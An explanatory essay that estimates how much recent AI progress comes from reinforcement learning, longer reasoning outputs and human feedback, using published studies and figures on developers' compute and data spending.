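The cost of training a model is spread over everyone who uses it, but a longer answer adds to the cost each time the model is used. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so much of the benefit requires extra compute for every question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out this argument and replies to it.

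Ord reanalysed the Claude models that Ho and Berg used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes. Ord extended that line back to the length of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. The gap between the line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is the improvement at equal length, and the rest of the newer model's gain comes from writing more.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
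|---|---|---|---|
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice problems for a mathematics contest (Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares are higher than Ho and Berg's half because, even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ho and Berg counted the benefit of those extra tokens as part of the training.

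Ord's split is more useful to a customer who pays by the token, and wants to know what the model can do at a given length, than to a historian. The older model probably could not have made good use of answers 30 times as long, so the gain from length also depended on the training. Like the 20 points that appeared only when compute and feedback were both present, this is a joint effect, and most of it would disappear if either the training or the extra tokens were removed.

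Epoch AI agrees that much of the gain comes from longer answers but doubts that they will stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and only 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by less, about threefold in eight months. Across tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of this decline may come from small models that imitate larger ones and do better on benchmarks than in real use.

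Ord also argues that reinforcement learning scales poorly. On a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much thinking raised a contest score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the benefit of 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. But the chart has no numbers on its compute axes and few data points. Epoch AI also points to a study in which a better training method more than doubled the improvement from each tenfold rise in compute. The factor of 10,000 may therefore describe OpenAI's methods in 2024 more than reinforcement learning in general.

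### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the generation before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released months earlier, yet it was better at coding and many other tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the new returns from post-training.

Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling post-training from 1% to 3% of pretraining compute raised the total by only 2%. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute.

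Epoch AI imagines a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new methods could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. This tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and differs between benchmarks. It also leaves out the cost of experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

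OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, because experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive, and good tasks take time to design and collect. Competition also made it risky to wait. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

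The saving depended on post-training using little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute more than fivefold. Epoch AI therefore expected this pace to last little more than a year, and OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

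### How developers divide compute now

The leading developers don't publish how they split compute between the stages. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. But Composer is a specialised coding model, and a general one may need a different balance.

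Counting operations also understates how much chip time reinforcement learning takes. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that developers achieve 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning that accounts for a quarter of the operations takes 40% of the chip time.

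Total compute has grown less than the progress in capabilities might suggest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases far less (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about five times that threshold. Better post-training is one likely reason, but better pretraining data and algorithms would have the same effect, and McCandlish's figure doesn't separate their contributions.

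At OpenAI, too, rapid gains no longer come from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis reports that the company relied only on post-training for 18 months but has since fixed its pretraining problems. thezvi dates the return of pretraining progress to GPT-5.3. A later OpenAI model's lead over GPT-4o therefore indicates the value of post-training less reliably than o1's lead did.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

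If post-training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, pretraining deserves more of the credit for the resulting ability. OpenAI takes roughly this view, describing pretraining as the source of a model's latent capabilities and later training as a way to draw them out.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence for it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained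 version.

A model might reach a correct answer by luck if it tries often enough, so the researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model got right less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one sound solution. The base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two contest problems.

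During one training run, the model's chance of solving a training problem in one attempt rose from 26% to 43%, while its chance of solving it in 256 attempts fell. This training is worth a good deal of extra compute when measured with one attempt, but its compute-equivalent gain is less than 1 when measured with 256, because the model got worse by that measure. Most users want the first answer to be right, but someone who can easily check answers might prefer the base model.

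Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve, so the effect they describe is specific to reinforcement learning. They tested models with at most 32 billion parameters and left open whether much longer training would change the result. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* later found a case in which reinforcement learning improved results on both single and repeated attempts, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues.

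The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues show why both sides can find support. Chess has a limited number of legal moves in any position, so the team could calculate the probability of every move before and after reinforcement learning. They tested whether training simply sharpened the model's existing preferences, which would mean

π_after(move) ∝ π_before(move)^α, with α greater than 1.

Suppose a model gives a wrong move a probability of 40% and the right move 2%, so the odds favour the wrong move by 20 to 1. With α at 2, the odds become 400 to 1. Sharpening raises the probability of the most likely move whether it is right or wrong, so it can never make a rare correct move the most likely one.

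On average, reinforcement learning sharpened the chess models' preferences, but the formula fitted only moderately well and the best value of α varied widely between positions. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it also raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, which sharpening can't explain. In other hard positions it reinforced a wrong move, which helps explain why the larger models' chance of success in 16 attempts barely improved.

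A move with a 2% probability is not strictly new, since the original model would make it about once in 50 attempts. But if a task needs ten such moves in a row, the original model would succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. For practical purposes, making each move reliable can create the ability to do the whole task.

### Better pretraining raises the return

The gain from post-training isn't a fixed multiple, since reinforcement learning helped the chess models more when they had more pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between 0.93 and 0.99. The tenfold gain that Ho and Berg found for GPT-4o might have been much smaller on a weaker base model.

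Shen and colleagues used these relationships to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting reinforcement learning too early wasted compute, because a weak model rarely succeeds and has little to learn from. With larger budgets, further pretraining helped less and the best share for reinforcement learning grew.

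These percentages come from small chess models and shouldn't be taken as advice for a commercial language model. The team did not search for the best split in its smaller test with a mathematics model. The percentages also apply only to success on the first attempt. Spending the compute on pretraining was often better for raising the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

### An upper limit for people's judgments

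The tenfold estimate covers everything that separates o1 from GPT-4o, including examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning, longer answers and any new preference data. OpenAI has not published the mix. Yue and colleagues credit the rise of reasoning models to a kind of training in which automatic checks supply the reward and no human labels the attempts. People's votes and corrections can therefore account for only part of the gain.

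If Ho and Berg's even split is right, training contributed a factor of about 3.2, and human feedback in the narrow sense contributed part of that. That part is probably small on mathematics and science tests, since RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score.

This limit applies only to feedback that OpenAI added between the two models. GPT-4o had already been trained partly on people's preferences, and the comparison doesn't count any benefit that o1 shares with it. The limit can also fail if another stage of training made the model worse, as when reinforcement learning erased the improvement in chat that Olmo 3 had gained from preference training.

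A limit from mathematics also doesn't apply to tests of what people prefer. InstructGPT's gain on those tests was far larger, and it came almost entirely from people's demonstrations and comparisons.

Human feedback in the broad sense could account for much more of the gain from reasoning, because someone has to supply the problems, reference answers and tests behind the automatic rewards. Epoch AI says that a shortage of good post-training data was one reason OpenAI couldn't scale up GPT-5's training further, and that the time needed to build RL environments is one limit on how fast post-training can grow. But only the tasks that people wrote for this training would count as human feedback.

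## What do developers pay for human feedback, and what does that reveal?

Developers rarely disclose how many tasks, votes or corrections they buy, but some of what they pay is known from company accounts, investors and reporters. This spending is indirect evidence of the value of feedback, because a developer has good reason to spend less on anything that improves its models little for the price.

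### Prices

The hourly rates below are what people earn for training models. The first three come from CBS News, and the attorneys' rate comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). SemiAnalysis gives the price of a simple website copy, and Barber and Denain collected the other prices in their interviews.

| What the developer buys | Price |
|---|---|
| An hour from a generalist | $50 |
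| An hour from a contractor at Mercor, a recruiting company, on average | $105 |
| An hour from an expert in psychiatry | Up to $350 |
| An hour from an attorney | Up to $400 |
| A task for reinforcement learning | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website for models to practise on | About $20,000 |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
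| A contract with an environment company, per quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Developers pay more per hour than workers receive. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a report by The Information summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). An hour at the average wage therefore costs the customer roughly $158.

### Total spending

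The most quoted total comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's actual spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would come to only $450 million. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does, though it buys from fewer vendors.

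The vendor Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and by June its revenue was running at $2 billion a year. This fits a report in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. SemiAnalysis estimated the annual revenue of Surge, another large vendor, at close to $1 billion in January.

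Developers spend far more on compute than on human feedback. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. In the same six months, all the foundation-model companies together paid Mercor about $560 million.

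In 2025, OpenAI expected to spend $19 billion on training in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. A few months later, it had raised that forecast to $32 billion, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

### From spending to value

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for compute and human data. If another million dollars of tasks would improve its model more than another million dollars of chips, it should buy more tasks and fewer chips. Each further purchase usually helps less than the one before, so a developer that spends well shifts money until the last dollar spent on each improves the model by the same amount.

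To get from this rule to a share of the credit, economists need to assume how the inputs combine. A common choice is

Q = k · Cᵃ · Hᵇ,

where Q is effective compute, C is spending on compute, H is spending on human data, and k, a and b are constants. One more dollar of compute raises the logarithm of Q by a/C, and one more dollar of human data raises it by b/H. Setting the two equal gives

b/(a + b) = H/(C + H).

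The left side is the share of the improvement due to human data when spending on both inputs rises by the same factor. The right side is human data's share of total spending. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion discussed at Anthropic with the $19 billion forecast for OpenAI, and conclude only that compute spending is far larger than spending on environments. With those figures, the formula gives human data 1/20, or 5%, of the improvement. Buying ten times as much human data would then improve a model as much as using 10^(1/19), or about 1.13, times as much compute.

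But the $1 billion figure is for Anthropic and the $19 billion is for OpenAI, which is larger. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering allows a better comparison. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending for 2025 at $7.33 billion, and Tom's Hardware gives $2.33 billion for the first half, which leaves $5 billion for the second. If between half and two thirds of the $5 billion went to training, research and internal use, as in the periods before and after, Anthropic spent about $9 billion on these from July 2025 to June 2026. That period is close to the year for which it had discussed the $1 billion.

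| Figures compared | Human data | Compute | Human data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan and OpenAI's older forecast for 2026 | $1 billion | $19 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic's plan and OpenAI's newer forecast | $1 billion | $32 billion | 3% |
| Anthropic's plan and its own compute, July 2025 to June 2026 | $1 billion | About $9 billion | 10% |
| A high reading of Wing VC's estimate and Anthropic's compute, 2026 | $0.45 billion | $11.9 billion | 4% |
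| Revenue of Mercor and Surge, and compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | $3 billion | $44 billion | 6% |

Anthropic's 2026 compute in the last two rows is double the estimate for the first half of the year. That total is probably too low, because the company is growing so fast. The last row has errors in both directions, because the two vendors also sell to other developers, while OpenAI and Anthropic also buy from other vendors and employ their own staff to build tasks.

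OpenAI's data budget suggests a similar share. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data "this year", falling to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The year is probably 2024, because the forecast came with a revenue estimate of $4 billion, and Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, so data would have been about 6% of that. "Training data" presumably includes licensed text as well as feedback, though.

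OpenAI's accounts for 2025 also set a loose upper limit on human data's share of its research and development spending. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year and paid $10.59 billion of it to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was mostly for training. The remaining $8.59 billion had to cover salaries, data and any other computing suppliers. Even if all of that had gone to human data, it would have been 45% of the total.

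These shares count only human data and compute. Including the pay of researchers who improve the algorithms would reduce human data's share. The shares also equal shares of progress only if spending on both inputs grows at the same rate. For example, if human data's share is 5% and spending on it rises tenfold while compute spending doubles, human data accounts for 15% of the gain. At Anthropic the two may have grown at similar rates, since its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

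### Why the bill can mislead

Developers can reuse human data, so a year's spending on it can overstate or understate the cost of the data behind that year's models. SemiAnalysis reports that developers buy website copies once and reuse them for later models. If a $20,000 copy serves four generations of models, it costs $5,000 per generation. A model may also benefit from votes and demonstrations that its developer paid for years ago, and this year's accounts don't include that spending.

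Some feedback is free, such as Arena votes and users' thumbs-up ratings. Developers can also make tasks out of old work. SemiAnalysis describes an automated system that turned about 450,000 proposed code changes into 21,336 checked programming tasks. It also says DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 tasks taken from GitHub. Commissioning that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million. This supply of old code limits what developers will pay for new tasks of the same kind.

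Prices also depend on factors that don't affect training. Two founders told Barber and Denain that a customer pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. A model learns just as much from one that rivals also have. SemiAnalysis suspects that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies partly to push prices down, and notes that investors' money can subsidise the vendors. Either could lower a developer's bill without changing how much its models learn.

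An attorney's hour costs eight times a generalist's largely because attorneys can earn a lot elsewhere. A sensible developer keeps buying hours until the last one is worth only what it costs. The earlier hours may be worth far more, so total spending can understate the value of the work. If $400,000 of legal work makes a product worth $10 million more, only the $400,000 counts as spending.

The formula also assumes that a developer can make up for less human data with more compute. If each task instead needs a fixed amount of compute, the two inputs are complements, and removing either one removes the whole gain. Each input's share of spending then depends on how much of it the training uses and on prices, so a rise in the price of chips would increase compute's share even if the training stayed the same.

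### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that tasks and compute are complements of this kind. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks and would benefit if developers paid more for them.

Erdil and colleagues base their estimate on the length of a model's attempt at a task, which they expected to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. xAI was then charging $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, so one attempt would cost $7.50. A training run with 64 attempts at the task would cost $480, and five runs would cost $2,400. They conclude that it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task if a poor task wastes $2,400 of compute. In August 2025, they predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models within about a year. Five months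 later, Barber and Denain's interviewees still put most tasks at $200 to $2,000.

The $2,400 figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Attempts at the time averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives only $480 over five runs. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, which would cut the figure to $600. Erdil and colleagues also value compute at the price customers pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and at that margin $2,400 of tokens would cost about $360 to produce. The customer price is still the right one for a developer that could have sold the capacity instead, as seems to be true of Anthropic, whose prospectus describes demand that exceeds its available compute.

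A cheap task wastes all its compute only if the model learns nothing from it. If training on a task takes $2,400 of compute, a $100 task costs $2,500 in total and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the cheaper task is the better buy if the model learns at least 74% as much from it. With $600 of compute, the threshold falls to 44%. The argument for expensive tasks therefore gets stronger as attempts get longer and use more compute, but it depends crucially on how much more a model learns from a $1,000 task, and Erdil and colleagues offer no training runs that measure this.

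Anthropic's budget provides a rough check. If the company spent $1 billion on tasks at $1,000 each, it would get a million tasks. Training on them at $2,400 each would cost $2.4 billion, which is plausible because it is about a quarter of the $9 billion Anthropic spent on training and research. If tasks cost $200 each, it would get five million, and training on them would cost $12 billion, more than its entire training and research spending. So either Anthropic buys mostly expensive tasks, or it spends less than the planned $1 billion on them, or the $2,400 estimate is too high.

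If a task costs $1,000 and the compute used to train on it costs $2,400, human work makes up 29% of the cost of reinforcement learning. Human data's share of the whole budget is much lower because the budget also covers pretraining and experiments. Under the spending rule, human data could therefore account for a large share of the gains from reinforcement learning but a small share of overall progress.

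### What additional human data buys

Experiments that change the amount or kind of human data avoid these problems, and some of the returns they find look very large at current wages. In the mathematics study that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, people's marks on 800,000 solution steps raised accuracy as much as using eight times the pretraining compute would have. At Mercor's $158 an hour, the marks would cost about $175,000 if each step took five seconds, or $2.1 million if each took a minute. Multiplying the cost of even a $10 million training run by eight would add $70 million. The comparison applies to one kind of test, but it shows that feedback can be worth far more than it costs.

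Returns can also fall steeply. In Ban and colleagues' experiment with FLUX.2-dev, increasing the number of Arena votes from 10,000 to 100,000 added 7 percentage points to the win rate, and increasing it to about 5 million added only 3.5 more. If generalists on $50 an hour had cast these votes at 30 seconds each, the first increase would have cost about $37,500 in wages, or $5,400 per percentage point, and the second about $2 million, or $580,000 per point.

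Two million dollars is still very little for a company that spends billions on compute. A developer might spend so little on votes because it already has nearly all it can use, in which case the low spending is poor evidence that votes matter little. The prices of expert-written tasks are much better documented than how much the tasks improve a model. A developer could measure that improvement by training the same model on a quarter, half and all of its tasks, with compute held fixed, and testing each version on work that none of the tasks covered.
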